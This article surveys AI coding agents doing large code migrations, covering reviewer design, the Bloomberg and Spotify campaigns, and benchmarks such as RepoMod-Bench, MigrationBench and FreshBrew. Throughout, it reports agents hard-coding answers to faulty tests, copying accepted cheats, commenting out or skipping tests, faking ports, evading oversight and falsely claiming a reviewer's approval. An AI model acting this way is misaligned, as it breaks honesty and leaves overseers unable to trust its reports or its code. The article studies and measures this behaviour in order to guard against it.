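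Using models from different developers should help if their weaknesses differ. Vaid also gave several models the same opportunity to cheat, and their cheating rates ranged from zero to nearly 100%. Those agents were writing code, so the result is only indirect evidence about reviewers. If using a second developer's model halved the share of faults that neither reviewer can catch, from 10% to 5%, and each reviewer still independently caught 80% of the rest, the pair would miss 8.8% of faults instead of 13.6%. A team can test this on its own code by giving the same planted faults to two reviewers that use one developer's models and two that use different developers' models, then comparing how many each pair misses.

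### False alarms

A reviewer told to assume that code is wrong will sometimes flag correct code. If 145 of Bun's 1,448 translated files contained a fault, a reviewer that flagged 80% of the faulty files and 10% of the sound ones would flag 116 faulty files and 130 sound ones. More than half of its alarms would be false.

A team with two independent reviewers must decide how to combine their objections. If one objection is enough to flag a file, the pair catches 139 faulty files but also flags about 248 correct ones. If both must object, the false alarms fall to 13, but the pair catches only 93 of the faulty files. False alarms take time to read, and a fixer may also damage correct code to satisfy an objection.

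Human reviewers are inconsistent too. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* describes a study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a model had written each one. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automated tests, some for basic functional errors. But they also approved only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. A model's false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without a human rate for the same code.

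Migrations offer an unusually good way to settle such disputes because the old program is available. The orchestrator can require each reviewer to supply an input on which the old and new programs differ, such as −3 and −4 for `midpoint`, and run both to check. Anthropic's benchmark scored bugs in much the same way.

This requirement would also discard some correct objections. In another of Anthropic's trials, the model spotted 13 of the bugs while reading the source, but its tool, which analyses code with symbols in place of numbers, confirmed only two. Memory leaks and faults that depend on timing are also hard to demonstrate with a single input. A sensible compromise is to fix demonstrated faults automatically and send serious but undemonstrated ones to a person.

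The orchestrator should also get each verdict directly from the reviewer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading oversight in about 2% of them, and of agents overstating success in a similar share. In some of these cases, the coding agent falsely claimed that a review agent had approved its work.

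### Looking for what is missing

CodeMeepo, which Habibi and colleagues built mainly at Microsoft, has a reviewer meant to catch omissions that someone couldn't spot by reading only the change. The system divides a migration into milestones, each with its own tests. One agent translates the code, and another runs the tests and diagnoses failures. The translator gets the diagnosis but not the tests, which makes it harder to write code that passes them without being correct.

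After the last milestone, a "parity verifier" compares the old and new programs one component at a time. The verifier is a language model with no file-editing tool, so it can't fill a gap itself and then approve its own repair. It lists everything that is missing, unfinished or replaced by a stub. Other agents turn the list into new milestones, and the verifier checks the program again when those are done. Ordinary code with fixed rules determines whether the migration continues, so an agent can't end it just by announcing that it has finished. But the rules rely on the verifier's report, so the migration can still end too early if the report is wrong.

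Habibi and colleagues tested the system on nine programs. The hardest was a 15,554-line Python program that manages the optical modules in network switches, which they ported to Rust. The new version passed all 105 tests, but the verifier found four behaviours that no test covered, including the program's command-line options and its wait for a newly inserted module to settle. The agents then added all four.

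Across the nine programs, CodeMeepo passed 1,334 of 1,348 tests. ReCodeAgent, an earlier multi-agent system that Habibi and colleagues rebuilt for the comparison, passed 1,129 using the same model. On the network program, a single agent passed 27 tests and ReCodeAgent passed 53.

It is unclear how much of this advantage came from the verifier, because Habibi and colleagues didn't run CodeMeepo without it. CodeMeepo also worked in milestones and repeatedly repaired its code against the same tests that produced its final score, while ReCodeAgent relied mainly on tests that it wrote or translated itself. The four recovered behaviours are better evidence of the verifier's value, but they don't show how many others it overlooked. Researchers could test this by deleting 20 components from a finished port and counting how many the verifier reports.

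Some checks don't need a model, because a script can report any function that has no counterpart in the migrated code. Habibi and colleagues recommend using a model mainly to judge whether each counterpart is a real implementation. They call the model's report a fallible assessment, which is fairer than calling the model a "verifier".

### Whether one agent's cheat spreads to others

Agents on a team often see code that others have already submitted, and Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied whether seeing it spreads cheating. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong test, so every correct solution failed. For example, a test for `midpoint` might expect 6 for the inputs 3 and 8, when the right answer is 5. An agent could cheat by adding a line that returned 6 for exactly those inputs.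 The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

In the main team experiment, agents could open a file of code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. A program labelled each submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so it accepted cheats and rejected honest solutions. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

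The 94% comes from one model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised that model's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. Two other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing one. The rate for gpt-4.1 rose from 9% to 86%, while gpt-5.6-terra went from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat.

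In the first round of the main experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the file was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this largely to a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without it, four of 68 team agents who had an empty file cheated. Many migration workflows give agents a similar message by treating a clean test run as the end of the task.

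Rejecting a cheat may not be enough to stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them (34%) also cheated. But this experiment had no comparison group that saw an empty file. In other experiments, the rate without a cheat to copy ranged from almost zero to 44%, depending largely on the instructions, so it is hard to tell how much the rejected code contributed.

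Warnings worked best when they came early. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test while the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated. When the program had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning. Starting with a new context also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, but the rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Among agents that had seen no cheat, the rate was 32% in both cases.

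Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating has also spread from agents that discovered it themselves. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on mathematical proofs. One found a way to get false proofs accepted, the proofs entered a shared library, and within 27 minutes the agents had marked the remaining 34 problems as solved. About 14% of the agents cheated and 24% reported the cheating, but Vaid notes that the agents that reported it could not stop it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* argues that cutting off communication would have removed these reports without preventing the cheating. An agent's objection has to be able to block a merge to be useful.

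In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) looked for the same effect in a setting closer to ordinary programming, a small program for calculating tax. Two tests agreed on a rate of 15%, but a third expected 116 for an input of 100, so no single rate could pass all three. Some versions of the repository already contained a special case for another input, with a comment recording its approval. Mawer ran Claude Code 200 times, and it never wrote the expected answer into the program. In 80 of these runs, the code being edited contained the old special case, and Claude Code never removed it.

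The choice of model could explain why Mawer's results differ from Vaid's. Mawer used Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and the only Claude model Vaid tested didn't cheat either. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so Claude models don't always cheat less.

Mawer's explanation is that agents learn to cheat from what they see a system accept. Vaid's agents read that work would be accepted if it passed the tests, and they saw a cheat that had just worked on the same problem. Mawer's agents saw an old exception for a different number, so either the model or the setting could explain the result. Running gpt-5.6-luna in Mawer's repository, or Sonnet 5.5 in Vaid's teams, would help show which. With no copying in 80 runs, the 3/n rule puts the rate below about 4%, but only for those two models on that one small program.

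The agents understandably left the old special case alone, since their task was to fix a different test and programmers usually prefer small changes. In a migration, though, a faithful translator would carry the special case into the new language, and a reviewer comparing the two versions would find that they matched. To remove such code, somebody has to assign the search for it as a separate task.

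## What changes when a migration covers thousands of repositories?

Sumner could merge the Bun port as soon as he trusted it. A company migrating thousands of repositories usually needs a separate decision from each repository's owners, who will have to deal with any fault the migration causes.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, provides the most detailed account of how repository owners respond. Corchero and colleagues ran two campaigns there starting in January 2026, covering about 8,600 candidate repositories. They opened 2,333 pull requests by the end of April, and owners had merged 729 of them by the end of June.

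The larger campaign moved about 6,700 C++ repositories from an old in-house build tool to CMake, which is widely used elsewhere. The other covered about 1,900 Python repositories whose programs shared one set of installed libraries, and changed each program to declare and bundle its own. Neither job was urgent. Bloomberg sets deadlines for work such as replacing expired language versions, but these old tools still worked, and most teams would have left them alone.

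### Which stages call a model

Each repository goes through five stages:

| Stage | What happens | Calls a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Classify and collect | Code assigns the repository to a category and gathers facts about it | No |
| Render prompt | Code inserts those facts into the category's template | No |
| Execute | The model edits the files (Python) or extracts the build settings (C++) | Yes |
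| Validate | Code runs fixed checks | Only to repair a failure, up to three times |
| Describe | The model writes the pull request's description | Yes |

In the C++ campaign, the model reads the old build file and lists the source files, libraries and settings in a fixed format. Templates then turn the list into a CMake file. If a template has a bug, one correction fixes it for every repository. Another 1,877 C++ repositories were so alike that an ordinary program could convert them without a model. The Python repositories varied too much for templates, so the model edited them directly.

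Each repository's category determines which instructions the model gets. Early on, the team used a model to assign the categories, but its answers varied between runs, its mistakes were hard to debug, and calling it for every repository in the company was wasteful. The team replaced it with a lookup in Bloomberg's own records. The Python repositories fell into 18 categories, but the team wrote detailed instructions for only three. Repositories in the other 15 got a generic prompt, and the team labelled the resulting pull requests as starting points.

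The team left more of the work to the model when it switched from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6. The engineers had spent weeks writing code to work out each Python program's dependencies because Sonnet 4.5 did this badly. Opus 4.6 could do much of it alone, so they made that code less strict and gave the model longer reference documents.

Ordinary code did the checking throughout. The checks can catch a mistake in the written changes, but if the checks are wrong, only the owner can still catch the problem.

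### How far a fault can travel

Corchero and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the campaigns' results to the depth of each campaign's feedback loops, meaning how far an error can travel before it reaches the first check that can catch it.

The C++ pipeline's repair loop was shallow. Suppose the model leaves a compression library out of its list of dependencies. The list passes the format check, but the build fails because the program calls functions from the missing library. The pipeline sends the error back to the model, which adds the library, so the owner never sees the mistake.

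A migrated Python program can pass the pipeline's checks and still fail after deployment. Python programs import the image library Pillow under the name `PIL`, so a program containing `import PIL` has to declare a dependency on `pillow`. If the migration declares the wrong package, the program still builds. The pipeline then runs it with `--help`, which prints instructions and exits. This works too if the program loads the library only when it has an image to process. The fault appears after the owner has deployed the program and somebody sends it an image. The owner has then wasted the time spent reviewing and deploying it, and the migration has to start again.

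The team dealt with this kind of mistake by building a single company-wide table that matches each imported name to the package that supplies it. Other faults that appear only when the code is in use could still be missed.

### What production records added

The Python pipeline could not test a program under real conditions, so it used records of how the program had run in production, including the Python version that ran each script and the libraries the script loaded.

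The pipeline compared those libraries with the imports in the source code. If a library appeared in both, the pipeline gave the model the version used in production. If it appeared only in the source, it might belong to a test or to code that never ran, so the pipeline gave the model the library's name without a fixed version. Libraries that appeared only in the records were usually there because another library depended on them, so the pipeline left them out.

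The records also showed plugins that a program can load while running even though they aren't named in its source code. Different groups of servers, according to the records, ran different versions of the same library, so a range of versions that worked on one group could fail on another, and no one could tell this from the source code.

Such records cover only what ran during logging, so a script that prepares annual accounts might not appear in them for 11 months. Corchero and colleagues consider the records essential, but they never compared the pipeline with and without them on the same repositories. They decided that such an experiment would cost too much and was unsuitable for live products. The records clearly contain facts the source code lacks, but the evidence that they improved the results is the engineers' own impression.

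### What the owners decided

Every pull request was at least two months old when the team counted the outcomes:

| | C++ build files | Python packaging |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests | 2,039 | 294 |
| Merged | 698 (34.2%) | 31 (10.5%) |
| Rejected | 165 (8.1%) | 64 (21.8%) |
| No decision | 1,176 (57.7%) | 199 (67.7%) |
| Merged, as a share of those decided | 81% | 33% |

The campaigns differed moderately in how often owners made a decision (42% of C++ requests and 32% of Python ones), but much more in what owners decided. This fits the feedback-loop explanation, since C++ owners received a build file that the pipeline had already built and tested, while Python owners had to deploy the change to find out whether it worked.

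However, the campaigns differed in other ways. The C++ repositories were more alike, so a correction made for one helped many others. That campaign also started earlier and had a part-time engineer to help with reviews. Owners may also see build changes as less risky. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) reports that build and CI changes were among the kinds of agent pull requests on GitHub most likely to be merged. Two campaigns are too few to separate these effects.

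A fairer test could use only the Python repositories. One owner complained that a change had broken unit tests the system could have run first, and the team now plans to run each project's tests before opening a pull request. If the team did this for a random half of the remaining repositories, it could measure how much the check affected owners' decisions.

The team estimates that the merged changes replaced well over a thousand person-days of manual work. At two person-days each, the 698 C++ migrations account for about 1,400. The net saving is smaller because the migrations also took people's time. If owners spent half a day reviewing and deploying each C++ migration, the saving would fall to about 1,050 person-days, before subtracting the time spent building the pipelines and working on requests that nobody merged.

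### What a merge rate leaves out

A merge rate depends on when it is measured, as well as on code quality and the owners' priorities. Owners were still merging C++ requests at a steady rate two months after the last one was opened, so the 34.2% merge rate underestimates the share they will eventually merge.

The merge rate also excludes repositories that never got a pull request. The pipeline opened one for 80% of repositories in the simplest Python category, compared with about 55% in the other two categories that had detailed instructions. When it didn't open one, it had usually found something it couldn't migrate safely. Stopping there is sensible, but it means a pipeline can raise its merge rate by attempting only easy cases.

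Some rejected changes were also useful. The 64 rejected Python pull requests were spread across 51 repositories, and the owners of 34 of these later completed the migration themselves. In 14 cases they reused most of the generated changes. Owners often started a new pull request because they could not add their own edits to the bot's. Counting all 34 would roughly double the campaign's total of 31 migrations, although some of those owners might have migrated anyway.

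Rejections are also hard to interpret outside Bloomberg. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests that agents had made to popular open-source projects. Only 36% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31% were rejected for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and 33% had no visible reason.

A merge can also make an agent look better than it was. In 15% of the 364 merged requests that Peralta and colleagues inspected, the agent had revised its work after a reviewer's feedback or a reviewer had edited the code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,210 merged bug fixes that found merging was a poor guide to the code's later quality.

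The merge rate can be much higher when owners want the changes. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes another Bloomberg tool, which makes small improvements such as removing unused code. One team ran it by hand, aiming for one pull request a day, and merged 32 of 39. The median request took just over two hours to close, and four of the seven rejected ones were duplicates.

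Pomona's changes were also much simpler than a migration, with a median of 37 changed lines, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking owners first. But it suggests that Bloomberg's engineers had no general objection to merging agents' work. Corchero and colleagues now want to let owners request migrations with deep feedback loops when they have time to test them.

### Spotify's Honk

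Spotify was automating fleet migrations before it had a coding agent. According to Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint*, the company has merged over 2.5 million automated maintenance requests, most without human review. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) reports that scripts could migrate 70% of the company's repositories in under a week, but the other 30% had too many special cases. One script, which updates Java libraries, grew to more than 20,000 lines.

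Spotify's agent, Honk, replaces only one part of an older migration system, the script that edits the code. The rest of the system still finds the repositories, opens the pull requests and tracks their progress. Honk runs Claude in a restricted container, where Claude can read and edit the code and call a tool to check its work. The tool identifies the type of project, runs the right formatter, build and tests, and returns only the important error messages, to save space in the agent's context. If a check fails at the end, the system doesn't open a pull request.

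Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes three failures this design is meant to prevent. If the agent produces nothing, somebody may have to make the change by hand, which is a minor annoyance. A pull request that fails CI wastes more of the owner's time. The most serious failure is a change that passes CI but is wrong, because reviewers struggle to spot one among thousands.

Early versions of Spotify's agent, Honk, took shortcuts such as commenting out failing tests or switching to an older version of Java. Spotify therefore added a second model, a judge, to compare each change with the original instructions. The judge rejected about a quarter of the agent's sessions, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent then corrected itself in half of the rejected sessions. Spotify had not measured how often the judge was right, and later removed it because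 it was blocking valid changes.

By then the agents had improved, and telling them to verify their own work was enough. Spotify still runs builds and tests outside the agent before opening a pull request. Both companies therefore rely on ordinary code for the last automated check.

By March 2026, teams at Spotify were merging 1,000 of Honk's pull requests every ten days. Six months earlier, merging that many had taken three months. Spotify doesn't report how many pull requests Honk opened, so these figures can't be compared with Bloomberg's merge rates. Spotify now also lets the person running a migration approve the pull requests it produces, which would raise the merge rate even if the code were no better.

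A later instalment of Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* describes a migration similar to Bloomberg's Python campaign. Spotify was replacing two datasets that about 1,800 data pipelines (programs that process data in stages) used directly. The pipelines used three frameworks, one of which was Scio. Scio code varied so much between teams that the engineers couldn't write adequate instructions for it, so they left it out. Pipelines in the other two frameworks were more uniform but rarely had unit tests, so their owners had to test the changes by hand.

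Honk produced 240 pull requests for this migration, and Spotify estimates that this saved ten weeks of engineering work. But Spotify also estimates ten weeks for migrating all 1,800 pipelines by hand, including the Scio ones that Honk didn't migrate. The true saving was probably smaller, especially after subtracting the owners' testing time.

Spotify and Bloomberg agree that review is now a bigger constraint than writing the code, and that agents do better when repositories resemble one another. Spotify sells Honk to other companies, but admitting that agents perform worse in its less uniform code does not help it sell the product.

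CircleCI, which sells CI services, uses a similar approach on a smaller scale. *We stopped doing migrations by hand. A bot does them now* (Alvis, 2026) describes how the company searches each repository with ordinary code before calling a model, so it pays for the model only where a change is needed. Alvis then reviewed about 150 draft pull requests before passing them to their owners. Bloomberg's central team did the same kind of review in batches. This at least saves hundreds of owners from having to find the same obvious mistake.

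Automatic merging removes the delay, but also the last person who might notice a fault. Singer reports in *AI Changed How Spotify Builds* that an automated library upgrade passed Spotify's checks this year but failed in production and affected users. Singer doesn't say whether an agent or a script made the change. Spotify is strengthening its checks, expanding its ability to roll back changes, and scheduling automated changes for the owning team's working hours.

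### When the whole company shares one repository

Corchero and colleagues suggest that companies with a single shared repository avoid some of these problems because one change can update all the affected code at once. Google keeps most of its code in such a repository, but Wright explains that it stopped making its largest changes this way long ago. Running all the tests was too difficult, and somebody was always editing one of the files being changed. Google instead uses a tool called Rosie to split each large change into pieces.

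The more important difference is who approves the pieces. Google can send every piece of a routine change to one "global approver", who uses software to approve those that match the expected pattern and reads only the unusual ones. The owners of the affected code can object, but they can't veto the whole change. The team that wants the migration must also do most of the work rather than leave it to everyone else.

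*Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale* (Christopher, Crossan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google made its software run on Arm processors as well as the x86 processors it already used. Rosie generated 84% of the project's 38,156 commits from fixed rules, without a language model. Owners refused the change for 5% of the first 300 or so packages, but only 0.6% of the next 600. Google then approved the remaining changes centrally, and there were no more refusals.

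The owners no longer had to agree, so that final zero is not evidence of quality. The rollback rate is more informative. A monitoring system compared each application's errors and crashes on the two kinds of processor, and stopped running an application on Arm if it performed worse there. The share of applications rolled back fell from 1.8% in early testing to less than 0.8% in the final phase.

A company with separate repositories could also approve changes centrally, and Spotify already merges many simple changes without asking the repositories' owners. But central approval works best when automated checks and monitoring can find the faults. If Bloomberg had approved the 199 undecided Python requests this way, its merge rate would have risen from 10.5% to 78%, but many of those programs would not have been tested under real conditions until after the merge.

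## How often do agents succeed when migrations are measured under controlled conditions?

Bloomberg's engineers counted every pull request they opened, including the ones that owners refused. Most published accounts instead come from people describing a single migration of their own that worked. A company that abandons a port after two weeks has little reason to announce it. If 20 companies attempted ports like Bun's and only the five that succeeded published their results, readers would see five successes and none of the 15 failures.

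A benchmark avoids this problem because researchers choose the tasks before they know how the agents will do, give every agent the same instructions, and report the failures too.

### How a migration benchmark works

Li, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *RepoMod-Bench*, asked agents to port 21 open-source programs totaling 1.6 million lines of code. They chose programs used from the command line or over a web interface so that the same tests could check a version in any language. They adapted 11,616 tests from the programs' own test suites, dropped any that depended on a program's internals, and confirmed that the original programs passed the rest.

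Each agent got the full source code, an empty folder and the commands that would build and run its port. It worked alone for up to four hours in an isolated environment. The researchers added the tests only after it had finished, so it couldn't write code that did nothing but pass them.

Hidden tests don't prevent every shortcut. In an early trial on ten programs, OpenAI's agent Codex passed 99.5% of the tests, but five of its "ports" ran the original program, and two relied on outside libraries or copied existing projects. Li and colleagues then added a rule against these shortcuts to the instructions and saw no more of them.

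The tests can also be wrong. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that after the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, repaired its faulty tasks and checks, the average pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80%. On another it fell from 53% to 37%, because the broken check had been accepting wrong answers. Habibi and colleagues checked whether their network tests would accept wrong answers by running an early version of them on a fake program that only wrote placeholder data. The fake program failed every test it should have failed.

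### How the pass rule changes the score

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *MigrationBench*, collected 5,102 repositories written for version 8 of Java and selected 300 of the harder ones. The task is to move each repository to Java 17. In the 2026 edition of the paper, one agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 gets three very different scores on the 300 repositories:

| What counts as success | Share that succeeded |
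|---|---:|
| The code compiles | 97.7% |
| The tests also pass, and none have disappeared | 71.7% |
| The libraries are also at their latest major versions | 15.3% |

The last score is very low, but the instructions asked only for a working build on Java 17. When Liu and colleagues told the agent to update the libraries as well, it succeeded on 45.7% of the repositories. With a tool for looking up the latest versions, it succeeded on 53.3%. They got the same result with 11% fewer calls to the model by having ordinary code update the version numbers and the agent repair whatever broke. Bloomberg divided the work in a similar way.

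An agent can't pass MigrationBench by deleting tests, because the test names have to stay the same and the number of tests run can't drop. However, half of the 300 repositories have eight tests or fewer, so passing them all may be weak evidence that the migration worked.

*FreshBrew* (May, Misra and colleagues, 2025) uses 228 Java projects whose tests run at least half of the code. To catch cheating, it also requires that the share of lines the tests run fall by no more than five percentage points. The researchers chose that limit after inspecting 50 attempts, in which legitimate changes lowered the share by less than 2.5 points and every drop of more than five points came from cheating. Some cheats caused smaller drops, so the rule misses them.

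The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced code that compiled for 79.8% of the projects and passed the tests for 63.2%, but only 52.3% also met the coverage rule. About one in six of the migrations that passed their tests failed on coverage. In one case, the agent had set the build tool to skip two failing tests. In another, an agent running GPT-4.1 had changed a test so that it would not run on newer versions of Java.

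The coverage rule also exposed a less obvious failure. After one migration, a component that tracked order shipments no longer loaded. The program caught the resulting error and logged it, so the test passed and the agent accepted the result. But coverage fell because the component's code no longer ran.

OpenRewrite, a tool that applies fixed rules, met FreshBrew's full standard on 7% of projects and kept the tests passing on 16% of MigrationBench's repositories. May and colleagues point out that developers use OpenRewrite to save time on a migration, not to do all of it.

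FreshBrew's scores are out of date, since its models date from 2025 or earlier and nobody seems to have published newer results. MigrationBench's scores are somewhat more recent and include one for the open model GLM-5, which reached 45.3% under the strictest rule after ordinary code had updated the libraries.

### Does success fall with size?

Li and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two models from late 2025. They ran each one in its developer's own agent and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative. The averages fell steeply as the programs got larger:

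| Lines in the original program | Programs | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Under 10,000 | 3 | 91.3% |
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 6 | 66.9% |
| 50,000 or more | 12 | 15.3% |

Corchero and colleagues cite this fall as evidence that models break down at scale without supporting software. The top row is weak evidence, though, because its three programs have 14, 762 and about 2,500 lines, and one agent's complete failure on one of them accounts for nearly all of the missing 8.7 points. The bottom row is stronger evidence. All four agents scored zero on a 162,000-line code formatter, and the best score on the largest program, a 211,000-line calculator, was 19.5%.

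Many of the large ports failed because the agents stopped early. They had four hours, but their average running times across the benchmark ranged from 16 to 39 minutes. Codex wrote 773 lines to replace the 162,000-line program. For a task manager with more than 52 commands, the agents typically wrote 10 to 12.

Other low scores came from ports that were nearly finished. One agent ported a tool that counts lines of code, but the port's counts were off by one, so it passed only 3.6% of the tests. Another agent's port of the same program passed 99.5%. The average score doesn't separate ports that need one correction from ports that have barely begun.

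Some faults were like the rounding fault in `midpoint`. One program uses text patterns to search code for leaked passwords, and Go and Rust accept slightly different patterns. Both agents running GPT-5.2 passed less than 6% of the program's tests, while both running Claude passed more than 90%.

Nobody seems to have repeated RepoMod-Bench with newer models, so 15.3% is not a reliable estimate of the current success rate. Related benchmarks suggest that today's agents would do much better. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes MirrorCode, a benchmark the research group built with METR. Agents must rebuild 25 programs without seeing the source code, which makes the task harder than a port. Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt one of them, a 16,000-line biology toolkit, in 14 hours for $251, and estimates that a person would need two to 17 weeks.

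The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the MirrorCode tasks, while Clark (2026) quotes Epoch AI's estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have solved about 30%. No model solved the largest programs. A solution had to pass every test, and failed attempts typically passed at least 90% of them.

More recent models score close to the maximum on some benchmarks of smaller programs. In *Zero2Repo* (2026), agents built 17 programs from scratch, and agents running GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 passed at least 94% of the hidden tests for every program.

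But size still seems to matter. *XStack* (November 2026) tested seven agents on migrating 20 machine-learning repositories. Six succeeded on the smallest repository, and none succeeded on the one with the longest chain of processing steps. Claude Opus 5 did best and was the only model to succeed on five of the repositories.

Small programs can be hard to migrate too. *ScarfBench* (2026) tested agents on migrations between three Java frameworks for business software. The best agent passed the tests on 12% of whole applications, and the best result on small examples of single features was only 15%. Many attempts failed before any test of behaviour could run, because the program wouldn't build or start.

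### When agents build on agents' code

In a long migration, agents soon work on code that other agents wrote, and they may maintain that code for years after the release. Two studies measured whether agent-written code is harder for agents to work on.

In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a method they call CodeThread. They removed the bodies of some functions from a real codebase and had an agent write them again. They kept only cases where the new code passed the existing tests. The agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, once starting from its own code and once from the original human code.

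Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, for GLM 4.7 on a set of long, professional tasks. The average drop was about 4 points for bug fixes and 8 for restructuring code. Each agent tried each task once, and some comparisons covered very few tasks. One drop of 12.5 points was a difference of two tasks out of 16.

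Programmers often estimate how hard code will be to maintain from its length or its number of branches and nested conditions. Patel and colleagues found that these measures, applied to the agents' first piece of code, didn't explain the difference. A better clue was whether the agent had changed how the code handled bad input or errors. For example, the human version of a function might stop with an error when a setting is missing, while the agent's version silently continues with an empty value. Both would pass the existing tests, but a later change that relies on the error would fail with the agent's version.

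When only one of the two versions led to success, the odds that it was the human version were 1.8 times as high if there was such a change. But a model acting as judge could trace only about a fifth of the failures it examined to changes of this kind, and most of the drop remains unexplained.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, followed agents through three tasks in a row. Their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, has 100 such sequences from 50 Python repositories. Each agent did the second and third tasks twice, starting once from its own earlier work and once from the human developers' version. The agents never saw the tests.

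The agents' success rate on the new task fell by 5.6 percentage points when they started from their own earlier work. If the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass, it fell by 14 points, from 33.6% to 19.6%. In 68% of cases, the code an agent started from already failed some of those earlier tests. Agents almost never fixed these faults by chance, and only 1.9% of the cases ended with every test passing.

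The disadvantage disappeared when the inherited code passed the earlier tests. Agents then succeeded 57.0% of the time on their own code and 54.3% on the developers' code, a difference that could easily be chance.

This seems to contradict CodeThread, where the agents' code also passed its tests but still caused problems. Pan and colleagues' use of newer models may explain part of the disagreement. The codebases also differ. SWE-Maintain's median repository has only 1,744 lines, so a small change in error handling has less other code to disrupt.

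According to both studies, agents should not build on code that contains faults existing tests can catch. A migration team can prevent this more easily than the agents in SWE-Maintain could, because it can run the old program's tests after every batch of changes. The 68% figure is therefore probably too pessimistic for a well-run port, and closer to what a team should expect if it translates everything before running any tests.

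### What the scores leave out

Most benchmarks use public code that models may have seen in training. Some tasks also have public answers. For example, RepoMod-Bench includes a port of the data-processing tool jq from C to Go, and a Go version called gojq already exists. The best agent still passed only 51% of the tests, so memory was not enough to complete the port. Epoch AI looked for signs that models had memorised MirrorCode's programs. Models rebuilt some programs with no such signs and failed on others that had them, but Epoch AI can't rule out that memory raised the scores. A company's private code is unlikely to be in the training data, so agents may do worse on it.

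Agents can also look up answers. In one test of building programs from scratch, *E2E-SWE* (2026) switched off network access so that agents couldn't download the originals. RepoMod-Bench left access on because agents needed to install packages.

FreshBrew, RepoMod-Bench and CodeThread ran each agent once per task, so they don't measure how much results vary between runs. Two results from RepoMod-Bench suggest that the variation can be very large. Claude Code passed 87.2% of the tests for the line-counting tool in the main experiment, but 7.6% in an earlier trial. The setup changed between the two, so chance may not be the only reason for the difference, but a single mistake like the off-by-one count is enough to cause such a gap.

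Most of the tasks are also much smaller than real migrations. Habibi and colleagues report that projects in CRUST-Bench, a benchmark of C-to-Rust ports, average about 958 lines. The median project in MigrationBench's harder set has about 7,350 lines. Bun's Zig code was two and a half times as long as the largest program in RepoMod-Bench.

Hardly anyone has tested whole teams of agents on migrations. Habibi and colleagues did so on nine programs, but only one was a large, working system. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) compares single agents with teams at building repositories from scratch, with one run for each combination. In four runs, the main agent finished its turn, which ended the session while subagents were still working, so some of the results also reflect the test setup.

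*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies several agents working in one codebase on tasks the size of a single bug report. A single agent, used as a ceiling for comparison, did better than the teams' average in most of the repositories. Tasks that small leave little work to divide among agents, so the result is weak evidence about how teams would perform on a port of Bun's size.

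### Why the million-line ports succeeded anyway

Bun's port would have scored zero on RepoMod-Bench before the agents began fixing compiler errors and test failures. RepoMod-Bench hides its tests so that agents can't tailor their code to them, but this also withholds the information that Bun's agents used most.

Bun's agents also had far more time, since the port took about 400 times as long as Claude Code's average run on RepoMod-Bench. Scripts tracked the remaining work, so agents couldn't end the job by stopping early.

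More time doesn't help much if agents can't tell what is missing. Li and colleagues had Claude Code work on ten programs over five sessions, each continuing from the last, without seeing any test results. The average score rose from 66.6% to 77.6%, but most of the gain came from fixing one of the programs, a line-counting tool. The score for a 55,000-line task manager rose only from 19.9% to 21.1%.

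Agents given both time and tests have done much better. *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026) describes ports of six programs that run code written in other languages. All six ports passed every test that came with the original programs. Each took 28 to 90 hours, cost $460 to $1,780, and needed only a few human interventions. One was a 7,525-line version of the calculator `bc`. Three of the four agents in RepoMod-Bench scored zero on `bc`, but that version has 117,000 lines, so the comparison is unfair.

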